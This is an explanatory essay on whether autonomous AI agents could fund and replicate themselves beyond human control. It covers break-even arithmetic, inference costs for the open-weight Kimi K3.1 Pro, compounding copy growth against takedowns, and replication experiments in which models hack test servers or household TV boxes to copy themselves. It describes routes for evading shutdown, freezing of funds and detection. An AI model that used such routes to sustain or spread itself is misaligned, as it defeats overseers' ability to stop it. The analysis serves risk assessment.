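# What autonomous AI agents could earn compared with what dangerous autonomy would cost

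## The question and the arithmetic behind it

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools, so that it can carry out many-step tasks such as browsing the web, writing code and making payments. Each step takes inference, the computing work a trained model does to produce output. Someone has to pay for that work, for the server the agent runs on and for any outside services it uses. A person or company usually pays, but in the past few years developers have started giving agents their own wallets and letting them try to cover these costs themselves. What could an agent's earnings pay for if no human controlled them?

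Whoever holds the secret key to a cryptocurrency wallet controls it in practice, and a program can hold a key as easily as a person can. An agent with a wallet can sell a service online and spend the proceeds on more inference, since some sellers of inference and cloud servers already accept cryptocurrency. iLands, a platform that opened in July 2026, has a similar system that uses its own tokens instead of cryptocurrency. *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide* (Koebler, 2026) describes iLands agents that email strangers with offers such as fact-checking an article for $20, so they can buy the tokens they run on. In a statement reposted by Smith (2026), the platform's founder said that 1,000 tokens are worth roughly $1 of computing and that the average agent spends about 230 tokens, or 23 cents, a day. An agent with no tokens left goes dormant. Most iLands agents still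 have sponsors. Human users buy about 80% of the tokens, according to Inc. Russia's summary of a report in *Nature*. A self-funding agent would have to earn at least its running cost without that help.

Sponsorship matters because it gives everyone else a way to stop an agent. A sponsor can lose interest or receive a court order, and the agent stops when the payments do. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026), a speculative design paper about agents that outlive their owners, points out that oversight and liability both depend on the human who funds the wallet and answers for the consequences. An agent that pays its own way can keep running without that human. It stops only if it runs out of money, and anyone who adds funds to the wallet can then restart it.

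Freezing the money is harder too. Banks and governments can monitor or block an ordinary account, but generally nobody can freeze a balance held directly on a blockchain (Marino and Juels, 2025, *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts*). Some control remains with exchanges that turn cryptocurrency into ordinary money, firms that hold keys for their customers, and issuers of stablecoins (cryptocurrencies pegged to a currency such as the dollar), who can freeze funds. Marino and Juels also list ways around these controls, such as using an exchange that barely checks identities. Still, even an agent with plenty of money needs to run on a computer that someone owns.

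Agents without sponsors could come about by design or by accident. *The Agent Economy* (2026) presents wallet-holding agents as a goal, economic peers of humans with identities independent of any operator. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, treats agents that nobody can shut down as a threat, whether someone releases one on purpose or a service agent escapes its sandbox and replicates. The earlier *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023) tested whether models could make money, for example through freelance work or cybercrime, and use it to get more computing power. Its definition does not require a model to escape from its developer, so it also covers a stolen model. By the same logic, it covers an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

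### Income, running cost and surplus

Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, give the condition under which an agent breaks even:

E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

E[R] is the agent's expected revenue over some period, say a week. The costs on the right add up to the running cost over the same period. They are inference, outside tools, cloud servers and storage, transaction fees, and money spent on failed attempts.

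The last item, the cost of retries, may be larger than it looks. *Agent Money Benchmark* (Chen, Hsieh and Fu, 2026) tested how well 12 models spend a client's money on data, and estimated that Claude Fable 5.2 wasted $21 of every $100 and GPT-6 Luna almost $71. The estimate counts missed points on research questions as waste, so it doesn't translate directly into a cost of retries, but a model that wastes a client's money would presumably waste its own too.

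An agent can pay for anything new only out of its surplus, which is its income minus its running cost, so income alone is a poor guide to what it can buy. Qu and colleagues cite a LinkedIn post about an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and took in about $200 in a week, and a running cost of about a dollar an hour for a model called MiniMax M2.5. These figures come from different systems, but as an illustration, an agent that earned $200 a week and ran around the clock at a dollar an hour would spend $168 and keep $32.

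*CoffeeBench* (2026) shows the same gap in a simulated coffee trade, where models run a roasting business for 90 days. GPT-6 Astra had about $10,000 more in sales than Claude Sonnet 5.5 but slightly less net income, roughly $14,400 against $15,900, though the difference in net income is well within the noise of three runs. GPT-6 Astra's inference bill was nearly three times as large, at $116 against $42. *CoffeeBench* reports the inference bill, which is real money, separately from the simulated net income.

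The timing of an agent's income also matters. *ClawCoin* (2026), a proposal for a currency for agents, models an agent's finances as a running balance, in which the next balance is the current one plus revenue minus operating cost. It treats an agent that can't pay for inference as offline in practice. So an agent, like any business that starts with almost no money, could be profitable over a month and still run out of money in the first week. In *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*, Schneier published an email whose sender claimed to be an agent with $4.75 in its wallet and 24 hours to turn it into $10. The obstacles it listed included payment services and freelance sites that take two days to settle. Nobody has confirmed that an agent wrote the email, and Schneier conceded that a person might have.

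### Four levels of independence

Breaking even is one step in a longer progression. Qu and colleagues sort agents into four levels, each with its own weak point. Below, a "copy" means one running instance of an agent, with its own tasks and memory.

| Level | What the agent can do | What stops it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool-assisted | Carries out long tasks using accounts and computing that a sponsor supplies | The sponsor ends the process or revokes its credentials |
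| 2. Self-funding | Holds money, buys its own services and breaks even | The host shuts down the machine or the account, whatever the balance |
| 3. Replicating | Rents new servers and starts copies of itself on them | Takedowns outpace new copies |
| 4. Adaptive | Also changes its own strategies, tools and code as conditions change | No single company or authority can |

Money by itself gets an agent only to level 2. Cutting off its funds no longer stops it, but the other means of stopping it remain, such as having a hosting company switch it off. A level 2 agent can survive on an income that exactly covers its costs, but a level 3 agent replicates, so it needs a surplus to pay for the copies.

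Some projects already aim to build agents that support themselves. Pplware's *Até onde pode ir uma IA com uma carteira de criptomoedas* describes Automaton, which a 21-year-old developer announced in February 2026. The agent is designed to start with a wallet, pay for its own servers and processing, and shut down if the wallet reaches zero. If it makes a profit, it can use some of the money to create and fund a copy. This design is not evidence that Automaton has earned money. Qu and colleagues, who think fully independent agents are a near-term possibility, conceded in April 2026 that there was little evidence of agents supporting themselves for long in realistic conditions.

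### What the surplus would have to buy

An uncontrolled population of AIs could face four costs that matter for judging the danger: running its existing copies, adding more copies, conducting influence campaigns, and training a new frontier model, one as capable as the best in existence. The first is part of the running cost, so income has to cover it before any surplus is left for the other three. Training differs from the other costs because the computing power used to train a model can afterwards run a very large number of copies of it, as the writer Holden Karnofsky has argued.

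Strategically significant scale means enough resources to affect states or leading AI developers. Ten agents that covered their server costs by selling $20 portraits would be self-funding but would fall far short of that scale. The definition sets no dollar threshold, and a single threshold probably wouldn't work, because a sum that pays for a large influence campaign might pay for very little of a training run. The arithmetic here uses a round budget of $1 billion a year.

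### How surplus turns into copies

Suppose each copy has a surplus of s dollars a month, and setting up a new copy costs K dollars, including whatever balance the new copy needs to live on until its first payments arrive. A population of N copies then has N × s to spend each month, which buys N × s/K new copies. If all of the surplus goes into copies:

monthly growth rate = s/K

After t months, one copy has become (1 + s/K)^t copies. A copy takes K/s months to earn the cost of setting up another.

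If s = $500 and K = $2,000, which are invented round numbers, each copy pays for another in four months and the population grows by 25% a month. One copy then becomes 10,000 in about 41 months (ln 10,000 / ln 1.25). There are only about 1,000 copies after 31 months, and the other 9,000 arrive in the last ten. This compounding is why forecasts can reach large numbers quickly. The Rogue Replication Timeline for *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress, had about 100,000 uncontrolled AIs in operation by November 2026.

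At a surplus of $500 a month, one copy yields $6,000 a year, so spending $1 billion a year would take the entire surplus of about 167,000 copies. On the same invented numbers, the population reaches that size after about 54 months. Money spent on an influence campaign can't also pay for new copies, so a population that spends its entire surplus on one stops growing.

Full reinvestment is a generous assumption even before that point. Qu and colleagues expect early versions of such agents to share a wallet with their developer or pay the developer something like a tax, since developers want a return. If the owner takes half the surplus, the monthly growth rate halves to 12.5%, and reaching 10,000 copies takes about 78 months.

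The copies' total income would have to be much larger than their surplus. Suppose each copy earns $2,500 a month and spends $2,000 on running costs, leaving the $500 surplus (invented numbers again). The 167,000 copies would then need to take in about $5 billion a year, or $417 million a month, to have $1 billion to spend. The market for services that agents buy by the call appears to be far smaller. AgentMarketIndex's *How AI agent services make money* valued the measured use of 96,056 services over the 30 days to December 2, 2026, at $74,931 at list price, or about 78 cents per service. That total is calls multiplied by published prices, not actual receipts. A population as large as the one in the example would have to earn its money elsewhere, through freelance work, trading or crime.

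People who have thought about this fall roughly into two camps. One is optimistic about what agents could earn, though many in it find the prospect alarming. They argue that an agent needs to be profitable in only one narrow line of work, and that falling inference costs keep widening the choice. Once one copy earns a surplus, they think, it can reinvest the money in running more copies, and the population could reach a strategically significant scale before anyone managed to stop it.

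Sceptics expect copies of an agent to compete with one another until each earns little more than it costs to run. They also expect hosts and police to find the copies easier to spot and shut down as their numbers grow. They think any that survived would be a nuisance at most, since companies and governments would have far more money and chips.

Qu and colleagues reply to sceptics that economic difficulty may delay self-funding agents but does not rule them out. That seems right, but it shows only that some agents could support themselves. Whether a population of them could afford the larger bills depends on two assumptions in the formula, both of which can be tested against real cases.

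One assumption is that income per copy stays constant as copies multiply. The growth rate is very sensitive to this, because running costs don't fall when customers pay less. In the example, a 10% drop in income, from $2,500 to $2,250, cuts the surplus in half, and a 20% drop wipes it out. Selection could counteract such a drop, since copies that make money more efficiently would tend to replace the rest, as *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues. But the more efficient copies would still have to share the same customers.

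The other assumption is that no copies are lost. A population that funds itself can start new copies no faster than s/K, so that is also the fastest it can replace copies in the race against takedowns that Qu and colleagues describe. If the population would otherwise grow 25% a month, losing one copy in five every month keeps its size constant.

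## Running an open-weight model on rented hardware: Kimi K3.1 Pro

The first of the four costs is keeping existing copies running, and inference is probably the largest part of it. A population that wanted to avoid shutdown would have good reason to use an open-weight model, because a developer can't take back weights that people have already downloaded. The strongest such model in late 2026 is Kimi K3.1 Pro. Its developer, the Beijing company Moonshot AI, published the weights on November 4.

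### What the model needs

K3.1 Pro has about 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training, but it uses only about 104 billion of them for each token, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. (A token here is a chunk of text, usually a bit shorter than a word, and is unrelated to the tokens that iLands sells.) The model uses only some of its parameters because it is a "mixture of experts", a design that SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 inference benchmarks* describes in its predecessor, Kimi K3, which is the same size. Nearly every layer of K3 contains 896 small networks, or experts, and a router picks 16 of them for each token. Two more experts process every token.

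This makes the model much cheaper to run than its size suggests, but it doesn't reduce the memory needed, because any of the experts could be used for the next token. IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* puts the weights at about 5.6 terabytes with 16 bits per parameter, or 1.4 terabytes with 4 bits. In practice a 4-bit version takes slightly more. The K3 download is about 1.56 terabytes, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, partly because Moonshot keeps some parts of the model at higher precision.

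Running K3 with the serving program vLLM requires at least eight of Nvidia's GB300 chips. Each has 288 gigabytes of memory, so eight have about 2.3 terabytes, which leaves roughly 0.74 terabytes after the weights. K3.1 Pro should need about the same, so the smallest deployment considered here is eight chips holding one full set of weights. Moonshot recommends 64 or more chips, and Mozilla, the nonprofit behind Firefox, described K3 in a September report as open but beyond the means of most people who download it.

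### Why one deployment serves many copies

A single running copy leaves most of the eight chips' capacity unused. To produce a token, a chip has to fetch the relevant weights from its memory, which takes much longer than the calculation that follows. It can then apply those weights to text from many copies in almost the same time as for one. Processing requests together this way is called batching, and without it a model of this size would be far too expensive for an agent.

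A mixture of experts needs large batches to benefit fully from sharing each fetch of the weights, because different copies use different experts. Each token uses 16 of the 896 experts, so a batch of 56 tokens gives each expert an average of one token (896 / 16 = 56). Most experts process tokens from several copies per fetch only when the batch is well above 56. This is one reason to spread the model over 64 chips, which have room for a much bigger batch.

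Memory limits batch size. An agent builds up a long history of instructions, web pages and tool results, and the chips store a processed form of it so that the model doesn't have to reprocess it all at each step. SemiAnalysis notes that long conversations strain chip memory, forcing operators to move some of this data to slower storage.

K3's published design allows a rough estimate of how many copies would fit. In 24 of its 93 layers, the model stores up to 576 numbers for every token of history. At two bytes per number, that comes to:

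24 × 576 × 2 bytes ≈ 28 kilobytes per token

A history of 50,000 tokens therefore takes about 1.4 gigabytes. The other 69 layers store a fixed-size record, which adds a few hundred megabytes, so each copy needs a little under 2 gigabytes. The 0.74 terabytes of free memory would hold about 370 copies.

Real deployments probably fall well short of that. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) reports that when the research group Epoch AI checked its model of chip performance by running K3 on GB300s, it got about half the predicted throughput. The bill below is therefore based on 160 copies on eight chips, or 20 per chip. Longer histories would lower that number. At the 262,000 tokens of history per request used in Epoch's calculations, only about 100 copies would fit even in theory. K3.1 Pro may do somewhat better than K3 here, since Moonshot replaced some of the attention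 layers with a type that processes long histories more efficiently.

### The bill for rented chips

How much a copy costs also depends on how much it reads and writes. Assume that each copy takes 20 steps an hour, day and night. At each step it rereads a history of 45,000 tokens, takes in 3,000 new ones, such as a web page, and writes 2,000, including its reasoning. Over an hour that makes a million tokens:

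- 900,000 reread
- 60,000 newly read
- 40,000 written

The proportions are fairly realistic. Rereading accounts for more than 85% of the tokens agents use on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to AI models, according to Inc. Russia. At one consulting company, rereading made up 96% of the input to its own agents. The total is more of a guess. An agent that worked twice as fast would cost about twice as much.

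Rental prices depend on the provider, the length of the contract and how scarce chips are. The bill uses an assumed round price of $5 per chip per hour, and all the rental figures scale with it. The cost of one copy is then:

cost per copy per hour = (number of chips × hourly rent per chip) / number of copies

The smallest deployment uses eight chips at $5 an hour each, which comes to $40 an hour, or about $29,000 a month or $350,000 a year. With 160 copies sharing it, each costs 25 cents an hour, or about $183 a month. If half the copies stop working, the rent stays the same, so the cost of each remaining copy doubles to 50 cents an hour. A single copy using all eight chips would have to earn $40 an hour to break even on inference.

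This is awkward for a population that starts small and grows one copy at a time. The first copy has to cover nearly the full rental cost of a deployment that can run 160, and the next 159 add almost nothing to it. The 161st requires a second deployment, which costs another $40 an hour.

### Buying the same tokens from a provider

A small population can avoid this problem by buying tokens from a company that runs the model for many customers. Moonshot charges $2 per million tokens of input to K3.1 Pro and $10 per million tokens of output. Providers usually charge much less for reread tokens. For K3, Moonshot charged 30 cents per million instead of the usual $3. If K3.1 Pro has the same 90% discount, rereading costs 20 cents per million tokens, and an hour of work costs:

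(0.9 × $0.20) + (0.06 × $2) + (0.04 × $10) = $0.70

Without the discount it would be $2.32, so an agent's bill depends heavily on how its provider charges for rereading.

At 70 cents an hour, running a copy around the clock costs about $16.80 a day, or $511 a month. The hourly rate is close to the $1 that Qu and colleagues cite for MiniMax M2.5. The monthly cost is about a quarter of the invented $2,000 running cost used earlier, though that figure covers more than inference. The daily cost is more than 70 times the 23 cents that the average iLands agent spends. Most agents today do far less work than one running around the clock on one of the best available models.

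The table compares the two ways of paying, rounding up to whole deployments of eight chips.

| Copies | Chips | Rent per hour | Rent per year | Same tokens from Moonshot, per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | $40 | $350,000 | $6,100 |
| 160 | 8 | $40 | $350,000 | $980,000 |
| 1,000 | 56 | $280 | $2.5 million | $6.1 million |
| 100,000 | 5,000 | $25,000 | $219 million | $613 million |
| 1 million | 50,000 | $250,000 | $2.2 billion | $6.1 billion |

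Renting becomes cheaper than buying tokens at about 57 copies, when the provider's bill reaches $40 an hour. For a large population that keeps its chips full, renting costs a little over a third as much as buying tokens. The real saving is probably smaller, because chips fail, demand for the copies' work varies, and someone has to keep the system running. But the assumptions would have to be quite far off for a large population to do better by buying tokens. Rent would have to rise to $14 per chip per hour, or the number of copies per chip would have to fall to about seven.

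The $1 billion annual budget would run about 457,000 copies on rented chips, or 163,000 at Moonshot's prices, so running time is fairly cheap relative to that budget. A thousand copies would cost about as much to run as a small company, and even a million would cost less than large AI companies spend on computing. But a few profitable agents could not come close to paying for a million copies, since each copy would have to earn at least $183 a month after its other expenses.

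A provider can read what its customers send to the model and close their accounts, while a company that rents out chips usually sees less of what runs on them. But an order for 50,000 of the newest chips is hard to hide. Buying tokens for a million copies would be hard to hide too, because they would use 24 trillion a day, more than three times the 7.3 trillion that Inc. Russia gives as the seven-day average for all agents on OpenRouter. For a thousand copies, either purchase would be much easier to miss.

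Closed models generally cost more. In Mozilla's September comparison, the best open-weight model cost 60% as much as the leading closed one and 30% as much as Claude Fable 5, while scoring two or three points lower on an index of AI ability. An agent that could earn more with a closed model might pay the difference, but the model's developer could then cut off its access.

### How fast the bill is falling

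These prices will soon fall. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls by about 47% a quarter, or about 13-fold a year. The estimate is based on the cheapest model that could reach each score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. In January 2025, for example, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

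The cost of an ability falls fastest when the ability is new, by about 66% a quarter at first and 32% a quarter two years later, perhaps because companies can charge a premium until competitors catch up. If the average trend continued for a year, a copy with K3.1 Pro's present ability would cost about 5 cents an hour from a provider instead of 70 cents, and a million copies would cost roughly $470 million a year instead of $6.1 billion. At the slower rate of 32% a quarter, a million copies would cost about $1.3 billion a year.

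The saving may be smaller in practice. One reader of the article, Nils Lehr, pointed out that investors have let AI companies sell at a loss, so part of the fall in prices may be a subsidy. A population that rents its own chips wouldn't receive that subsidy. Another reader, who posts as Mira, argued that the cost of finished work includes retries and checking, and probably falls much more slowly than the cost of answering benchmark questions. That seems plausible for agents, which often fail partway through long tasks.

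A population that ran the same weights forever would also miss most of the saving. By Roodman and Bye's measure, the price of AI has fallen six times faster than the price of computing power. Most of the difference presumably comes from better models and more efficient software. To benefit, the copies would have to keep switching to newer models that do the same work with less computing.

### More chips, but more demand for them

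The supply of computing power for agents is also growing quickly. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* compares all the AI chips sold up to the second quarter of 2026 with the total a year earlier. Their capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold, while their peak computing power grew only 2.6-fold. Allowing for uncertainty about sales, Epoch puts the growth in capacity between 4.2-fold and 5.1-fold. The capacity measure estimates how many agent requests a chip can handle at once, which depends on memory and the connections between chips as well as raw speed. By this measure, a GB300 is worth eight of Nvidia's older H200s.

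Epoch expects growth to slow. The chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much capacity as those sold a year earlier, a smaller increase than that of the total stock. The next generation of Nvidia chips should also bring a smaller jump, to about 2.2 times the capacity of a GB300.

More computing capacity makes a rogue population of a given size easier to overlook. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, estimates that up to nearly 2 billion agents could soon exist if they ran on cheap models. A million rogue copies would be about 0.05% of that number, though they would use a larger share of the computing power if they ran on a model as big as K3.1 Pro.

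Rents will not necessarily fall. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) found that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply. Consistent with this, agents on OpenRouter have increased their token use 14-fold since early February 2026. But nearly all of their growth relative to human users comes from rereading their histories, which takes less computing than other work, so the token count overstates the growth in demand for computing. Memory may be the tighter limit, because it has to hold the histories that agents reread. Micron, a memory maker, expects the industry's shortage to get worse in 2027 and 2028. If rents doubled to $10 per chip per hour, a million copies would cost $4.4 billion a year.

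### The price of staying near the frontier

Cheaper inference helps a population only if a model with last year's abilities can still earn money. A copy that kept using K3.1 Pro would soon be competing with agents that used better models, and as inference gets cheaper for everyone, customers will expect to pay less for the same work. The population might have to keep switching to the best models to maintain its income.

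The price of doing that changes differently from the price of a fixed ability. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that much of the recent progress on benchmarks came only from using more expensive models. Moonshot's prices, however, have been falling. The hour of work that costs 70 cents with K3.1 Pro would have cost $1.05 with K3, which came out about three months earlier. This drop of a third is smaller than the average quarterly fall in the price of a fixed ability, but K3.1 Pro is also a better model than K3.

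A population of agents running on open weights gets these improvements without paying for the training. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* reports that the cost of training frontier language models has risen about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. The population therefore depends on companies that can afford the training and are willing to give away the result. If Moonshot and its competitors stopped publishing weights, existing copies could keep running and would probably still get cheaper to run, but they would fall further behind newer models every month.

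For now, open-weight models lag closed ones by only a few months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), by the engineer Sebastian Raschka, compares the date each open-weight model became available with the release date of the first closed model that scored at least as well. Most lags were between two and six months. According to HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*, K3.1 Pro matched Claude Fable 5.1, which had come out 64 days earlier. K3 had lagged by 95 days, DeepSeek-R1 by 130 and Amazon's Ergo by 175.

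The lag is shortest when measured on release day, and it grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. By December 3, K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. It scored 337 on the index that Raschka used, and the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Estimates that don't depend on release days are somewhat longer. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months in the first part of 2026, and Mozilla's estimate in September was about 4.4 months.

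The gap also varies a lot between tasks. In Moonshot's own tests, K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of computer work through text commands, against 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5. On a scientific version of the test, it scored 38.1%, against 68.1% for GPT-6 Astra. It is also behind at hacking, with 74.7 on ExploitBench against GPT-6 Astra's 100. Moonshot removed cybersecurity material from its training data to limit misuse, which would matter to a population of agents that planned to support itself by theft. In Agent Arena, which ranks models by their performance in real users' sessions, K3.1 Pro came first among open-weight models but 13th overall.

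All these comparisons assume that the population can run the largest open-weight models. In Mozilla's report, the best open-weight model that fits on a single server scored 10 points below the leading closed model, and the best that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below. Tom's Hardware notes that both gaps are larger than the headline lag of four months. Smaller models are much easier to start with. Thinking Machines' Inkling-Small runs on a single Nvidia B300, which would cost $5 an hour at the rent assumed here instead of $40. A population that had to run on cheap or stolen devices would be limited to models of that size or smaller, and would have to compete for work against much more capable agents.

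## Replication experiments and a forecast of 100,000 self-funding AIs

The second of the four costs is that of adding copies, which is K in the monthly growth rate, s/K. A fleet of file-sharing servers that doesn't use a language model is perhaps the closest thing to a test of that formula.

### Servers that rent more servers

In *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money*, Dogariu and Pouwelse (2026) designed servers that share freely licensed videos over BitTorrent and hold their own bitcoin. Every 12 hours, each server applies a fixed rule. If it has less than 30 days of hosting left, it buys more. If it has money to spare, it rents another server, installs its own software there and passes on 40% of its remaining bitcoin. A server with less than two days left sends its money to the richest server it can find and lets its lease run out.

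Hosting costs €98 per server for 30 days. With the default settings, a parent must have a reserve of 90 days of hosting, worth about €294, left after paying for a child. This reserve varies between 81 and 114 days because each child inherits its parent's level of caution with a small random change.

Dogariu and Pouwelse ran the real software on one workstation, with replicas of the bitcoin network and the hosting marketplace, and a simulated day passed in about 22 seconds. In the first run, they gave one server €10,000 and no income. Within 25 days, it had copied itself into a fleet of 33. The first server died on day 49 and the last on day 153. At €98 a month per server, €10,000 pays for about 102 months of hosting. The original server could have run alone for more than eight years, but with no income, copying only used up the money sooner.

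In the second run, simulated customers paid each server ten times its rent. About half the payments were lost in the overloaded replica network, so servers received roughly five times their rent. The fleet grew to about 70 by day 60. The workstation could handle only about 60 servers reliably, so the experimenters cut off all income when the fleet reached 60 and restored it when the fleet fell to 40. The fleet then fluctuated between about 40 and 80 until the run ended on day 510, with 268 births and 190 deaths.

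The storage the fleet provided implies an average of about 55 live servers, so roughly 20% died each month even though nobody was trying to shut them down. Pauses in income presumably caused most of those deaths. Cautious servers survived the pauses no better than the others, and the less cautious half reproduced about 50% faster when money was coming in, so selection favoured spending on copies over saving under this pattern of income.

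The experiment is good evidence that software can rent, set up and fund more servers without a person's help. It provides much less evidence about income, because the experimenters supplied the money themselves, at a rate they describe as well above what file sharing could realistically earn. They treat getting users to pay as the main open problem.

A €98 server also couldn't run a large language model. Inference for a copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro working around the clock costs about $511 a month at Moonshot's prices. Under the seedbox rule, a parent would need one month's inference for the child and three months' in reserve, or about $2,000. The child would have to save the same amount before copying itself. The invented figure of $2,000 for K in the earlier example is therefore about right for a cautious population that buys its tokens. A population with smaller reserves could grow faster, but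 more of its copies would run out of money.

### What losses do to growth

With losses, the growth formula becomes:

monthly growth rate = s/K − d

Here d is the loss rate, the share of copies that are shut down or run out of money each month. In the earlier example, where the population grew by 25% a month, a loss rate of 10% cuts growth to 15%. One copy then takes about 66 months to become 10,000 (ln 10,000 / ln 1.15), up from 41.

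| Monthly loss rate | Net monthly growth | Months from one copy to 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 25% | 41 |
| 5% | 20% | 51 |
| 10% | 15% | 66 |
| 15% | 10% | 97 |
| 20% | 5% | 189 |
| 25% | 0% | never |

Raising monthly losses from zero to 5% adds ten months, while raising them from 15% to 20% adds more than seven years. At the seedbox fleet's average death rate of about 20% a month, the population would take nearly 16 years to reach 10,000.

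A population grows only if the average copy runs long enough to pay for its replacement. At a loss rate of 10% a month, a copy lasts ten months on average and can fund another every four months, so it funds about 2.5 new copies before it is lost. If hosts and police shortened the average copy's life to less than four months, the population would shrink, even if they never found every copy.

Small populations are also more fragile than the formula suggests, because it describes averages. With a 10% monthly loss rate, a single copy has about a one in three chance of being lost in the four months it needs to fund another (1 − 0.9^4 ≈ 34%). A copy whose server is shut down without warning might also lose its savings, unless another copy holds the key to the wallet, whereas a seedbox server can transfer its bitcoin before its lease runs out.

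### Copies on other people's machines

A copy that breaks into someone else's computer doesn't have to pay for hosting. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could do this. The paper comes from Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI capabilities. In over 1,000 runs, the researchers told agents to break into a test server, copy a model onto it with the software needed to run it, and start the new copy. A run succeeded if the copy responded to a request.

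The best of the open-weight models, Qwen3.6-27B, succeeded in 33% of runs against the first target. It needs only one A100, an older Nvidia data-centre chip. The larger Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, which ran on two H100s, succeeded in 19%. These percentages exclude runs in which the model refused. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B refused in 77 of its 124 runs, so it succeeded in about 7% of all runs.

Closed models can't copy their own weights, so they copied Qwen3.5-122B-A10B instead. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, succeeded in 81% of its runs, compared with 6% for Claude Opus 4, released nine months earlier. In 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute found that leading models were good at obtaining computing power but struggled to copy themselves onto it and keep their access.

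Starting from one prompt, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes per copy, with each new copy attacking the next machine. If one attempt in three succeeds and failures take just as long, a new copy takes about 2.7 hours of one chip's time, which would cost $13 at the $5 an hour assumed earlier for much newer chips. A self-funding copy that rented its computing would need to save about 150 times that amount.

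But the researchers supplied easy targets. Each server had a single weakness, no further defences and a suitable chip. Outside the laboratory, a copy would have to find such machines, and the owner of an expensive chip would probably soon notice someone else using it. So although theft lowers K, it presumably raises the loss rate. The researchers also told the models to replicate, so the experiments didn't measure how often a model would try it unprompted.

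A Toronto-led team built a similar prototype in mid-2026. It spread across a network of Linux, Windows and smart devices and ran open-weight models on the machines it had taken over. The team put the attacker's marginal cost of each new infection at zero. When K is that low, money no longer limits growth, so s/K is of little use for predicting it. Growth then depends on how quickly copies can find suitable machines and how long they can keep them.

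Agents that never move a model could be cheaper still. *personality self replicators* points out that weights are hard to steal, partly because the files are very large, and considers agents that might spread without them. Such an agent could presumably copy its instructions and memory, which are small text files, and buy inference from a provider. It would still need somewhere to run. The essay calls one advertised host for unsupervised agents a likely cryptocurrency scam, but says a working one could plausibly appear within a year. These agents would still have to pay for inference, so the formula applies to them in full.

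### Fifteen television boxes

Unlike data-centre chips, badly secured household devices are plentiful and cheap. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, tested whether a model could run on such devices. Their team at Anthropic bought 15 unbranded Android TV boxes for about $55 each and split Google's Gemma4-26B-A4B, a 26-billion-parameter model, across all of them. Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens a second.

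That is about 34,000 tokens a day (0.39 per second × 86,400 seconds), less than a copy of K3.1 Pro writes in an hour under the earlier assumptions. The boxes cost $825 in total, and how long they would take to earn that back depends on what their tokens are worth.

| Price used | Per million tokens | One day's output | Time to earn $825 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $50 | $1.68 | 16 months |
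| Kimi K3.1 Pro | $10 | 34 cents | 6.7 years |
| Rented chips with the same output | $1.07 | 3.6 cents | 63 years |

The first row is an upper bound because it uses the price of output from Claude Fable 5, and nobody would pay that much for output from a far weaker model. The price comes from *Mythos Begets Fable, Cursor's Composer 2.5, Agents Building Agents*. The second row is probably too generous as well, since K3.1 Pro has about 100 times as many parameters as Gemma.

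The last row is the most realistic of the three. It relies on Anthropic's estimate that two million hijacked boxes could run about 133,000 copies of Gemma but would do only as much inference as 40 H100 chips (Tom's Hardware, *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*). At $5 per chip per hour, a high price for a chip of that age, 40 H100s cost $200 an hour, or about $1.75 million a year. Each box's computing power would therefore be worth about 88 cents a year.

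If each box draws 5 watts, 15 of them use 1.8 kilowatt-hours a day. At 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, that electricity costs 27 cents, more than seven times the value of the boxes' output in the last row. An agent that had to pay for its own hardware and electricity would never buy these boxes. They make sense only if someone else pays for both, and even then a thief would get very little computing for the effort.

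The boxes do offer persistence, since no company could switch off a population of AIs scattered across millions of homes. It is less clear whether a model could spread to them. Zhou and Freeman tested this on eight simulated Android devices with no password protection. GLM-5.2 spread to all eight in four of five trials and to seven in the other. But GLM-5.2, which has 744 billion parameters, ran on a separate server and installed a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. As Tom's Hardware points out, this falls well short of a small model copying itself. The models that could complete the task were too big for the devices, and those small enough to fit kept making mistakes.

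Zhou and Freeman expected small models to catch up with GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their historical rate. The 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5-9B has already got a model running on eight of nine types of hardware. In another test, copies that inherited notes from earlier attempts raised their success rate from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% later, according to Scripps News' *AI could soon spread through cheap smart devices, Anthropic warns*.

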